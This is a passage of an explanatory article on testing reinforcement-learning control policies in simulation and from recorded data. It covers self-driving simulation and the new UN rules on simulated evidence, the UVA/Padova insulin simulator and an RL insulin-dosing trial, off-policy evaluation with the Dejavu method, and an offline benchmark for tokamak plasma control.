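| Waymax | Short scenes from recorded driving | 187 in 44,097 scenes | Five avoidable and the policy's fault |

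The team classified the collisions itself, and many of its explanations are convincing. In 41.7% of the Waymax collisions, the scene began with the car already touching something, usually a pedestrian. But each scene covers less than 100 metres, so all 44,097 Waymax scenes together amount to less than 4,410 kilometres of driving. The scenes contain more difficult situations than an average road does, but this is still far too little driving to draw any conclusions about fatal accidents.

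In a long simulated test, the policy drove an average of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. However, the same policy controlled every vehicle in the test, and the team had set all of them to put safety first and reduced the random disturbances used in training. The test therefore shows that these simulated drivers can share a road with one another for a very long time, but not that one of them would do as well among people who are tired, drunk or looking at their phones.

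Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that they worked only in simulation and that claims about real roads must wait for methods of transferring the policy. They also largely left out perception. The policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users as numbers, whereas a real car has to work them out from cameras and other sensors, and even a good policy can't be relied on to avoid a cyclist the car hasn't detected.

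Later work suggests the results depend on how varied the simulated traffic and roads are. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) says that self-play policies often adapt too closely to their own behaviour, and that Gigaflow's random rewards reduce this problem. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a policy trained on 100 maps caused collisions in 28.9% of tests among vehicles that followed a standard driver model. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data reduced this to 16.8%. Training on 50,000 maps instead, without human data, reduced it to 3.8%.

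*CaRL* (2025) reports a score of 93.1 on the nuPlan benchmark after training on a thousandth as much data as Gigaflow, which scored 93.8. Either most of Gigaflow's billion miles were unnecessary, or the benchmark is too easy to show what they added. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's approach with open software, as a step toward driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. The resulting policies did not match Gigaflow's performance.

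Companies have nevertheless adopted the idea. PlusAI, which develops self-driving trucks, explains in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that it trains this way because the most dangerous interactions are so rare that a person can drive for years without encountering a particular one.

### Hazards that nobody modelled

A simulator contains only what its designers put into it or what their recorded data include. A hazard missing from both has zero probability in simulation, and neither importance weights nor more simulated miles can correct for that. Feng and colleagues divide a driving scene into six layers and say their tests mainly covered two, road geometry and moving objects. The tests left out weather, among other things. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that complex road layouts, traffic behaviour and realistic sensor readings are also hard to simulate.

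In December 2023, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stretched across two lanes. The robotaxi had wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo recalled the software. Waymo had driven billions of miles in simulation before the collisions. A fleet's miles are also not fully independent trials, because every car runs the same policy and a situation that one car handles badly is likely to cause trouble for the others.

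One reply is to make simulated worlds more varied. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises Gigaflow for leaving out construction zones, groups of crashed vehicles, cars parked at the kerb and jaywalking pedestrians, and generates varied driving scenes automatically. The criticism is partly a matter of degree, since Gigaflow includes pedestrians and its policy handled simulated road closures. Automatic generation can produce combinations that no engineer would have thought of, but only from parts that someone chose, so a generator without tow trucks will never produce a pickup being towed backwards.

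A second reply is that a car need not recognise a hazard to respond safely. Gigaflow represents every fixed obstacle as a vehicle that never moves, so its policy should steer around a fallen tree much as it would around a parked van, provided the sensors detect it. This works less well when the unfamiliar object is moving. In Phoenix, the mistake was in predicting the pickup's motion. A car that stopped for every object whose motion it could not predict would often block traffic or risk being hit from behind.

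Real driving can also put an upper limit on how often unmodelled hazards cause deaths. If a fleet drives n miles without such a death, the rule of three puts the rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. But this brings back the original problem of needing too many road miles. Showing that unmodelled hazards alone cause fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles takes 275 million miles without such a death, however good the simulator is at everything else.

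Engineers can learn faster by counting new types of dangerous situation than by counting deaths. Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 dangerous situations and sorted them into types, and 50 of the types have occurred only once. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the chance that the next dangerous situation will be of a new type at about 50 / 10,000, or 0.5%. If that share keeps falling as the fleet drives further, the simulator's list of hazards is becoming more complete. The estimate does not measure how harmful the remaining types will be, and it applies only to the places and seasons in which the fleet has driven and to situations that someone noticed were dangerous.

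### What regulators accept as evidence

On 24 June 2026, the vehicle standards forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approved two parallel rules for automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to UNECE's *ADS: Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a manufacturer must test its system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It must also monitor the vehicles once they are in use, which is how it would learn of hazards missing from the simulator.

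The manufacturer compiles the results into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the rules do not set a single performance figure to meet. The software company AUTOCRYPT says in *The UN GTR for ADS* that the system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. Kalra and Paddock found this comparison very hard to make by test driving when the measure is deaths.

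A change made in June 2026, recorded by UNECE, requires manufacturers to document the intended scope and identify the limitations of each simulation toolchain, the linked programs that simulate the car, its sensors and its surroundings. London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* gives a longer list, based on an earlier draft: manufacturers must state their assumptions and sources of uncertainty, estimate numerical errors, and explain any differences between simulated and real results. The draft set no minimum accuracy, but manufacturers were expected to use better simulation where the risk was greater.

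London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators, and the title was premature, because neither UN rule yet binds manufacturers by itself:

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Conditions for simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Technical Regulation | Established on 24 June 2026, but takes effect only through national law | Documented scope and limitations, alongside track and road tests |
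| UN Regulation No. 185 | Still going through formal adoption | Same technical requirements |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | In force, amended in March 2026 | Authorities assess results from virtual toolchains against set criteria |
| Chinese national standard | Drafting finished and approval under way in June 2026 | Standardised test scenarios that build on the UN's combined testing approach |

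Twelve parties, including the United States, China, the European Union and Japan, voted for the Global Technical Regulation, and three abstained, according to UNECE. Each country can apply it through government approval or through self-certification, in which manufacturers declare that their vehicles comply. Under Regulation No. 185, by contrast, participating countries recognise one another's approvals of vehicle types.

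The responsible committee sent the draft of Regulation No. 185 to the United Nations on 28 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of the official notice, so the earliest this can happen is around the end of January 2027. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) also gives January 2027 as the starting date.

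The European Union already had binding rules in its 2022 type-approval regulation for fully automated vehicles, which includes criteria for judging a manufacturer's validation results, "in particular validation results from virtual toolchains". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has published technical guidance on assessing whether a toolchain is credible. According to UNECE, a separate UN regulation on driver assistance, where a person must watch the road at all times, has an annex on the same subject. In China, a mandatory national standard was awaiting approval in June, according to Wang's *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026).

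An authority can check a manufacturer's safety case with its own tests. The European Commission's *ADS: Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026) suggests that these tests may also be virtual, as long as they stay within what the toolchain can reliably simulate. Virtual tests are efficient, but if the authority runs them on the manufacturer's toolchain, they will miss any hazard the manufacturer forgot. A simulator built by someone else would be a better check, although on the DIII-D tokamak even a second, independent simulator missed the suspected sensor error.

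The rules also don't specify how closely simulated results must match real ones before an authority accepts them. Negotiators were still working on such details after the vote. UNECE's draft *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) went to the September session to help manufacturers and authorities interpret the requirements in the same way. Until they share an interpretation, one authority could accept a simulation campaign that another would reject.

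## Testing insulin dosing on virtual patients and past records

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted simulated evidence for some insulin controllers since 2008, while vehicle authorities are still working out how to judge such evidence. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose (sugar) out of the blood, so they have to supply it themselves. An artificial pancreas automates much of this. A sensor measures glucose every few minutes, a controller calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it under the skin. The usual target range for glucose is 3.9 to 10.0 millimoles per litre (mmol/L). Glucose that stays above this range for years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves, and a single severe fall below it can cause seizures, unconsciousness or death.

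### Why trial and error is too dangerous

Even fast-acting insulin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect, and it keeps working for several hours. Suppose one unit eventually lowers an adult's glucose by 2 mmol/L. The reading is 12 and the target is 6, so the controller gives 3 units. Half an hour later the reading has fallen only to 11.5, and a policy that reacts only to the current reading gives another 2.75 units. Unless the person eats, the two doses will lower glucose to 12 − 2 × 5.75 = 0.5 mmol/L, which could be fatal.

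The pump cannot take back insulin it has delivered. Its lowest input is zero, so the most a controller can do to prevent low glucose is stop the pump. A person with a glucose reading of 7 mmol/L and 3 units of insulin still to act is within the target range but heading for 1 mmol/L. Only sugar, or an injection of the hormone glucagon, can then prevent a severe low. A policy that explored with random doses would often put people in this position, and their readings would show the mistake too late for the pump to correct it.

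### The UVA/Padova simulator

The Universities of Virginia and Padova developed a simulator that can stand in for the patient. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* describes its four parts: a virtual patient, a sensor with realistic errors, a controller and a pump.

The patient model divides the body into compartments, each of which holds some glucose or insulin and counts as perfectly mixed. Food passes through the stomach and gut, glucose moves between the blood and other tissues, and insulin moves from under the skin into the blood and liver. For glucose in the blood, the model calculates

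rate of change = liver output + absorption from food − uptake that needs no insulin − loss through the kidneys − net flow into other tissues

Insulin reduces the liver's output of glucose and helps the other tissues use it. The model reproduces the delay in these effects by having insulin pass through several compartments first.

The full model has 13 differential equations, and 36 parameters describe each virtual patient, according to *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors*. The simulator has 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The developers drew their parameters at random from a joint distribution, as *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* explains, so combinations that are rare in the distribution are also rare in the simulator. *Diabetes Technology* reports that 24 hours of automatic control take less than 2 seconds to simulate. One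 computer can therefore simulate a day of control for all 300 patients in about ten minutes.

The simulator has needed substantial corrections. The 2008 version underestimated low blood sugar, the main danger of a bad controller. The 2013 version made insulin's effect nonlinear at low glucose levels and added glucagon, which the body releases to raise glucose. In that version, the same meal still produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and dinner. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* says that the 2017 version fixed this by varying insulin sensitivity over the day and adding the rise in glucose that many people have around dawn. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* says that the simulator still lacks physical activity, which can lower glucose sharply.

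### What the FDA accepted

In 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in designing artificial pancreas controllers and testing their safety before human trials. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* says the acceptance covers preclinical trials of "certain insulin treatments" and gives new types of insulin and glucose sensors as further examples. According to *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes*, nobody has since used animals to design artificial pancreas algorithms. Some researchers still use animals for validation. *Validation in diabetic rats of a fully automated insulin delivery system* argues that simulation cannot include every disturbance a real system will face, so it reduces but does not eliminate the need for animal trials.

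Human trials remained necessary. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* calls testing in a controlled laboratory setting an essential step before people use a system at home, where conditions are less predictable. Simulation allows tests that would be unethical or impractical in people, such as a lost sensor signal, a badly calibrated sensor or a large meal that the user forgot to announce. A controller that fails on virtual patients can be rejected without a human trial. *Diabetes Technology* stresses that good performance in simulation does not guarantee good performance in people, so a controller that succeeds there still needs human trials.

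Despite that acceptance, trials on virtual patients still generally fall outside established regulatory frameworks, Balmus, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. Regulators are moving toward risk-informed assessment, in which a model needs stronger evidence when more depends on its results and errors would do more harm. Recent international guidance on using models in drug development has brought regulators' approaches closer together. Balmus and colleagues conclude that wider use of virtual trials will require thorough comparison with experimental and clinical results.

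Researchers use virtual patients mainly to test conventional controllers, but a reinforcement learning policy may also have trained on the same patients for thousands of simulated days. If the simulator makes low blood sugar too rare, as the 2008 version did, the policy can learn to keep glucose close to the lower limit and then pass a test that has the same flaw.

### Learned dosing on virtual patients

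Much of the research on learned dosing concerns meals. Most current systems are hybrid, meaning that the user has to announce each meal and estimate its carbohydrates so that the controller can give a bolus, a larger dose delivered at once. *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems* (Ahmad, Beneyto and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* describes a system that detects an unannounced meal from the glucose readings and uses a learned policy to choose the bolus. The insulin acts late in such a system, because glucose must already be rising before the system can detect the meal, and the insulin then takes an hour or more to work.

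*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* combines reinforcement learning with a predictive controller and a component that limits unsafe doses. Its experiments used ten virtual adults and ten virtual children from Simglucose, an open-source version of the UVA/Padova simulator. The simulations included sensor errors and pump delays. Simglucose has only 30 virtual patients, a tenth as many as the full simulator, so there are fewer unusual patients to test on.

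Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*, give reinforcement learning a smaller role. Their main controller plans doses with a learned model of the patient, and a fixed safety layer then keeps each dose within programmed bounds. They separately tested reinforcement learning as a way to suggest plans for the controller to consider. But bounds on single doses cannot prevent every episode of low blood sugar. In the earlier example, a limit of 4 units would have allowed both the 3-unit and the 2.75-unit doses.

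Zhang and colleagues also warn that averages can hide vulnerable patients. If nine virtual patients spend 1% of the day with glucose below 3.9 mmol/L and the tenth spends 21%, or about five hours, the average is 3%, which still meets the common clinical goal of less than 4%.

### A trial in 16 hospital patients

The most advanced human evidence for an insulin-dosing policy trained by reinforcement learning comes from type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin and some patients need injections. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023), Wang, Liu and colleagues used the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai to build a patient model, which predicts how glucose will respond to treatment, and let the policy practise on it. They also trained the policy to imitate the doctors' doses in those records, which kept its own doses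 within a reasonable range.

The patient model was far from exact. Its predictions for the next day were off by an average of 2.13 mmol/L, about a third of the width of the target range. The team therefore introduced the policy in stages:

- **Comparison with doctors.** On 40 past cases, the policy's doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.18 units on average. The figure was 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors.
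- **Blind review.** On cases from another hospital, experts preferred the policy's plan to the treating doctor's 64% of the time.
- **Use at the bedside.** Specialists treating 20 patients reviewed the recommendations and decided whether to adopt them. By the second review, they adopted 77.5%.
- **Treatment trial.** The policy recommended doses for 16 patients over five days, and doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations.

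| Measure in the treatment trial | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average glucose from finger-prick tests (mmol/L) | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Time between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time below 3.9 mmol/L | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Time above 13.9 mmol/L | 10.6% | 0.9% |

Glucose improved without a noticeable increase in low readings, and no patient had a severe low that required treatment. But the trial had no control group, and ordinary treatment would probably have helped too, since the patients were in hospital to get their glucose under control and ate hospital meals. With only 16 patients, the true rate of severe lows could still be as high as 17% at 95% confidence. The doctors could also reject any dose, so the trial tested the policy combined with their review.

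Human trials in type 1 diabetes have tested related methods. In a small randomized crossover trial described in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a neural network kept glucose in range 86.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for an established predictive controller. Glucose was below range 1.9% of the time with the network and 1.8% with the controller, and the network needed only a sixth of the computation. The trial shows that a neural network can deliver insulin about as well as a proven controller, but this network did not learn by reinforcement, so the trial does not show that a policy trained by trial and error can do the same. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses* (Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of automated dosing for people who inject insulin. It used a Bayesian method, which updates its estimates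 for each patient as data arrive.

### Judging a new policy from old records

Wang and colleagues also used their records to estimate how well the new policy would have done, without giving its doses to anyone. They used importance weighting, the same method that corrects the crash rates from simulated traffic. To weight a record, they divided the new policy's probability of choosing each dose in it by the clinicians' probability of choosing that dose, then multiplied these ratios together.

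Suppose clinicians choose between doses A and B and give B 20% of the time, while the new policy would give it 90% of the time. Each B then has a weight of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, and each A has a weight of 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125. A patient who received B five times in a row has a weight of 4.5⁵, or about 1,845.

The new policy would give five Bs in a row to 59% of patients, but the clinicians gave them to only one in 3,125. Among 10,000 records, about three will contain this sequence, and those three should account for 59% of the total weight. If five Bs in a row caused a severe low in one patient in ten, there would be a 73% chance that none of those three patients had one. The 10,000 records give about as much information as nine patients treated with the new policy.

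Wang and colleagues used a common variant that divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. This makes the estimate vary less and keeps it between the worst and best recorded results. However, the estimate still depends mostly on the same few patients, and it is biased when there are few records.

Reweighting the records can't correct for a dose that clinicians never give, just as it can't correct for crashes that never occur in simulation. Missing information causes a different error. If a doctor gives less insulin because a patient feels too ill to eat, and the record omits the reason, the lower dose may appear to cause an outcome that came from the missed meal. Wang and colleagues found that patients whose actual doses were close to the policy's recommendations had better glucose control. The recommendations may have been good, or the doctors' doses may have been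 closest to the policy's for patients who were easy to treat.

*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* compares the estimated rewards of a learned policy and of clinicians. The policy was trained on the records of 5,228 patients. On 920 further patients, its estimated reward was 0.0, compared with −1.29 for the clinicians. In an external group of 649, the policy scored −0.63 and the clinicians −1.02, so the policy still did better, but its advantage shrank from 1.29 to 0.39.

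### Replacing a safe policy with Dejavu

A controller's own records avoid one of these problems, because engineers can calculate exactly how likely the controller was to choose each input, which nobody can do for a doctor. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) use these probabilities to decide whether a policy trained in simulation may replace one that already runs safely. Their method, Dejavu, is general, and they did not test it on insulin dosing. The new policy, called the candidate, sends no inputs to the plant until it has passed Dejavu's test.

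A policy counts as safe if its expected total cost, with later costs discounted, stays within a limit. For each recorded run of the existing policy, Dejavu calculates an estimate of the candidate's cost:

X = Σ γᵗ · min(ρ₀ × ρ₁ × … × ρₜ, ρ_max) · cₜ

Here cₜ is the cost at step t, γ is the discount factor, and ρₜ is the probability that the candidate policy chooses the recorded input, divided by the probability that the existing policy chooses it. Each cost is weighted only by the ratios for inputs up to that step, since later inputs cannot have affected it. The cap ρ_max keeps a few runs from dominating the estimate.

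The test works like a series of bets that the candidate is safe. Dejavu rescales X to a number Y between 0 and 1 and the cost limit to a number m on the same scale, after a small allowance for costs beyond the end of the run. It starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each run by

1 + λ(m − Y)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the run. The capital grows when the estimated cost is below the limit. If the candidate's true cost is above the limit, the bets lose money on average, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Dejavu therefore approves the candidate when the capital reaches 1/α.

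For example, take m = 0.2, λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, so the capital has to reach 20. If every run gives Y = 0.1, each one multiplies the capital by 1.05, and the candidate passes after 62 runs. A single run with Y = 0.8 multiplies it by 0.7, which cancels about seven runs at Y = 0.1. The engineers can check the capital as often as they like and stop as soon as it reaches 20. Repeated checking would make a false approval more likely with an ordinary test designed for a fixed number of runs.

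### A guarantee for unlimited updates

Dejavu sets a lifetime limit on the chance of wrongly approving an unsafe policy and divides it into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, which never add up to more than 1. Each share covers all the candidates tested against one existing policy. If every update had a 5% chance of a wrong approval, the chances would add up to 100% after 20 updates, and the guarantee would be worthless.

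Dejavu reuses both its error budget and its data. When a candidate passes its test, the error probability allowed for that test carries over to the next one. This is valid because approving a truly safe candidate is not a false approval, so it uses none of the budget. When a candidate fails, Dejavu reuses the recorded runs to test the next candidate. In the experiments, the lifetime budget was 7.5%, plus 2.5% for the possibility that the initial policy was unsafe. The probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy is then at most 10%, however many updates there are.

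The guarantee holds however inaccurate the simulator is. A simulator that makes candidates look safer than they are will produce more candidates that fail or need a lot of data, but it does not make a false approval more likely. The sim-to-real gap therefore costs time instead of safety, provided that the method's assumptions hold:

- The initial policy is safe, and the cost of a single step has a known maximum.
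- The combined weights never exceed the cap.
- The engineers do not use the existing policy's current records to train or choose the candidate.
- The recorded runs are independent, start under the same range of conditions, and come from a plant that does not change.

The existing policy must also choose its inputs partly at random, or its records will contain no information about the alternatives. For an insulin pump, this would mean deliberately varying doses within safe limits. The assumption that the plant does not change is also doubtful for a patient, whose response to insulin shifts with illness, exercise and age. Tangri and Calliess list changing conditions and plants that run without restarts as problems for future work.

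### Three simulated benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks. In each, they trained the candidates in one simulator and used another, with different settings, in place of the real plant.

| Task | What costs 1 point per step | Cost limit | Difference between training and "real" plant | Average share of weight kept under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | Running faster than 3.21 m/s | 5 | Includes 10–30% higher gain | 0.80 |
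| PointGoal | Entering a hazard | 8 | Includes 10–30% higher gain and a one-step delay | 0.92 |
| IcyLake | Standing on an icy tile | 1.4 | Success setting of 0.30–0.40 instead of 0.50 | 0.98 |

Dejavu stayed within its lifetime safety limit on all three tasks, over 20 training runs each, and earned more reward than two other safe methods. One of these, an older method that also tests candidate policies on recorded data, hardly improved on the initial policy. The other, SPiDR, trains in simulation and penalises the policy for entering states where varied simulators make different predictions. It trained without data from the "real" plant, but its penalty needed tuning for each plant. Constrained policy optimization, which learned directly on the "real" plant, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the cost limit.

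The assumption about the cap did not fully hold, because not every value in the table's last column is 1. Cutting weights can only make the candidate look safer than it is. If the share kept on HalfCheetahVelocity was 0.80 at every step, the estimated cost could in theory be too low by up to 20 points, four times the limit. Tangri and Calliess measured the deployed policies' true costs separately, so the evidence for safety on this task comes from those measurements, not the proof.

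Dejavu also needs a lot of data. On HalfCheetahVelocity it used an average of 9.57 million steps from the "real" plant. At one insulin dose every five minutes, collecting that many steps would take 91 years with one patient, or about a month with 1,000. Candidates whose expected cost is close to the limit need the most data. The limit on HalfCheetahVelocity was 5, but by Tangri and Calliess's formula, a candidate in the first test would need more than the permitted 1,024 runs on average unless its expected cost was below about 2.9.

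Dejavu limits only the average cost, so an insulin system would still need a safety filter for individual doses and separate checks on the patients who respond worst.

### Learning a plasma model from past discharges

Engineers can also use records to train a model of the plant, then test new policies in that model. This avoids the enormous weights, but the test's accuracy depends on the model's. Degrave and colleagues doubted that the TCV tokamak's archive could replace a simulator, but in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion*, Bao, Sonker and colleagues (2026) used DIII-D's records to build a benchmark called RL4F.

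The team trained 25 neural networks on about 18,000 DIII-D discharges from nearly a decade. Each network predicts how the plasma will change in the next 20 milliseconds. The team then produced 5,882 artificial discharges by starting from recorded plasma states, replaying the recorded inputs, and letting the networks predict the response. Policies learn only from 5,282 of these discharges, and the benchmark tests the policies on the same networks with targets taken from 300 others.

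The policies control the gas supply, the microwave heating, and the power and torque of the particle beams. They must match a target profile, which gives the value of a quantity at 33 points between the plasma's centre and its edge. The table compares each result with imitation learning, which is trained only to copy the recorded inputs.

| Profile | Best method | Error compared with imitation | Best method without a learned plasma model |
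|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | RAMBO | 55% lower | 26% lower |
| Density | COMBO | 20% lower | 4% lower |
| Temperature | MOPO | 40% lower | 24% lower |
| Pressure | MOPO | 41% lower | 31% lower |

The best method on each task learned a model of the plasma from the artificial discharges and trained its policy in that model, but no method was best on every task. RAMBO had the lowest error for rotation, but its density error was 84% higher than imitation's. MOBILE did worse than imitation even on rotation. An operator therefore could not safely assume that a method that did best on one task would do well on another.

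Sina Tech's *不上真机，如何评测等离子体控制器？* (2026), published in December, reports on an enlarged version accepted for the NeurIPS 2026 conference. It adds tasks for the safety factor and for normalised pressure, for a total of six. Methods with a learned plasma model again came first on every task, with three different methods sharing the wins.

RL4F compares algorithms fairly, but it does not measure how a policy would perform on the tokamak. The same networks produce the training data and score the result, so any error in them affects both. Bao and colleagues describe one set of good results as coming "in the absence of the sim-to-real gap". The score measures only the distance from the target profile, with no penalty for approaching a disruption. The artificial discharges cover only the steady middle phase, not starting up or shutting down the plasma.

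Tests on the machine give the approach some support. Sonker reports in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation and Density Profile Control in Tokamaks* that policies trained from records ran in real time on DIII-D and controlled the rotation profile in initial shots. According to Bao and colleagues, those policies were trained on the same set of networks that RL4F uses. This is good evidence that the networks are accurate enough to control rotation, but a policy for pressure or temperature would need its own tests in real shots.
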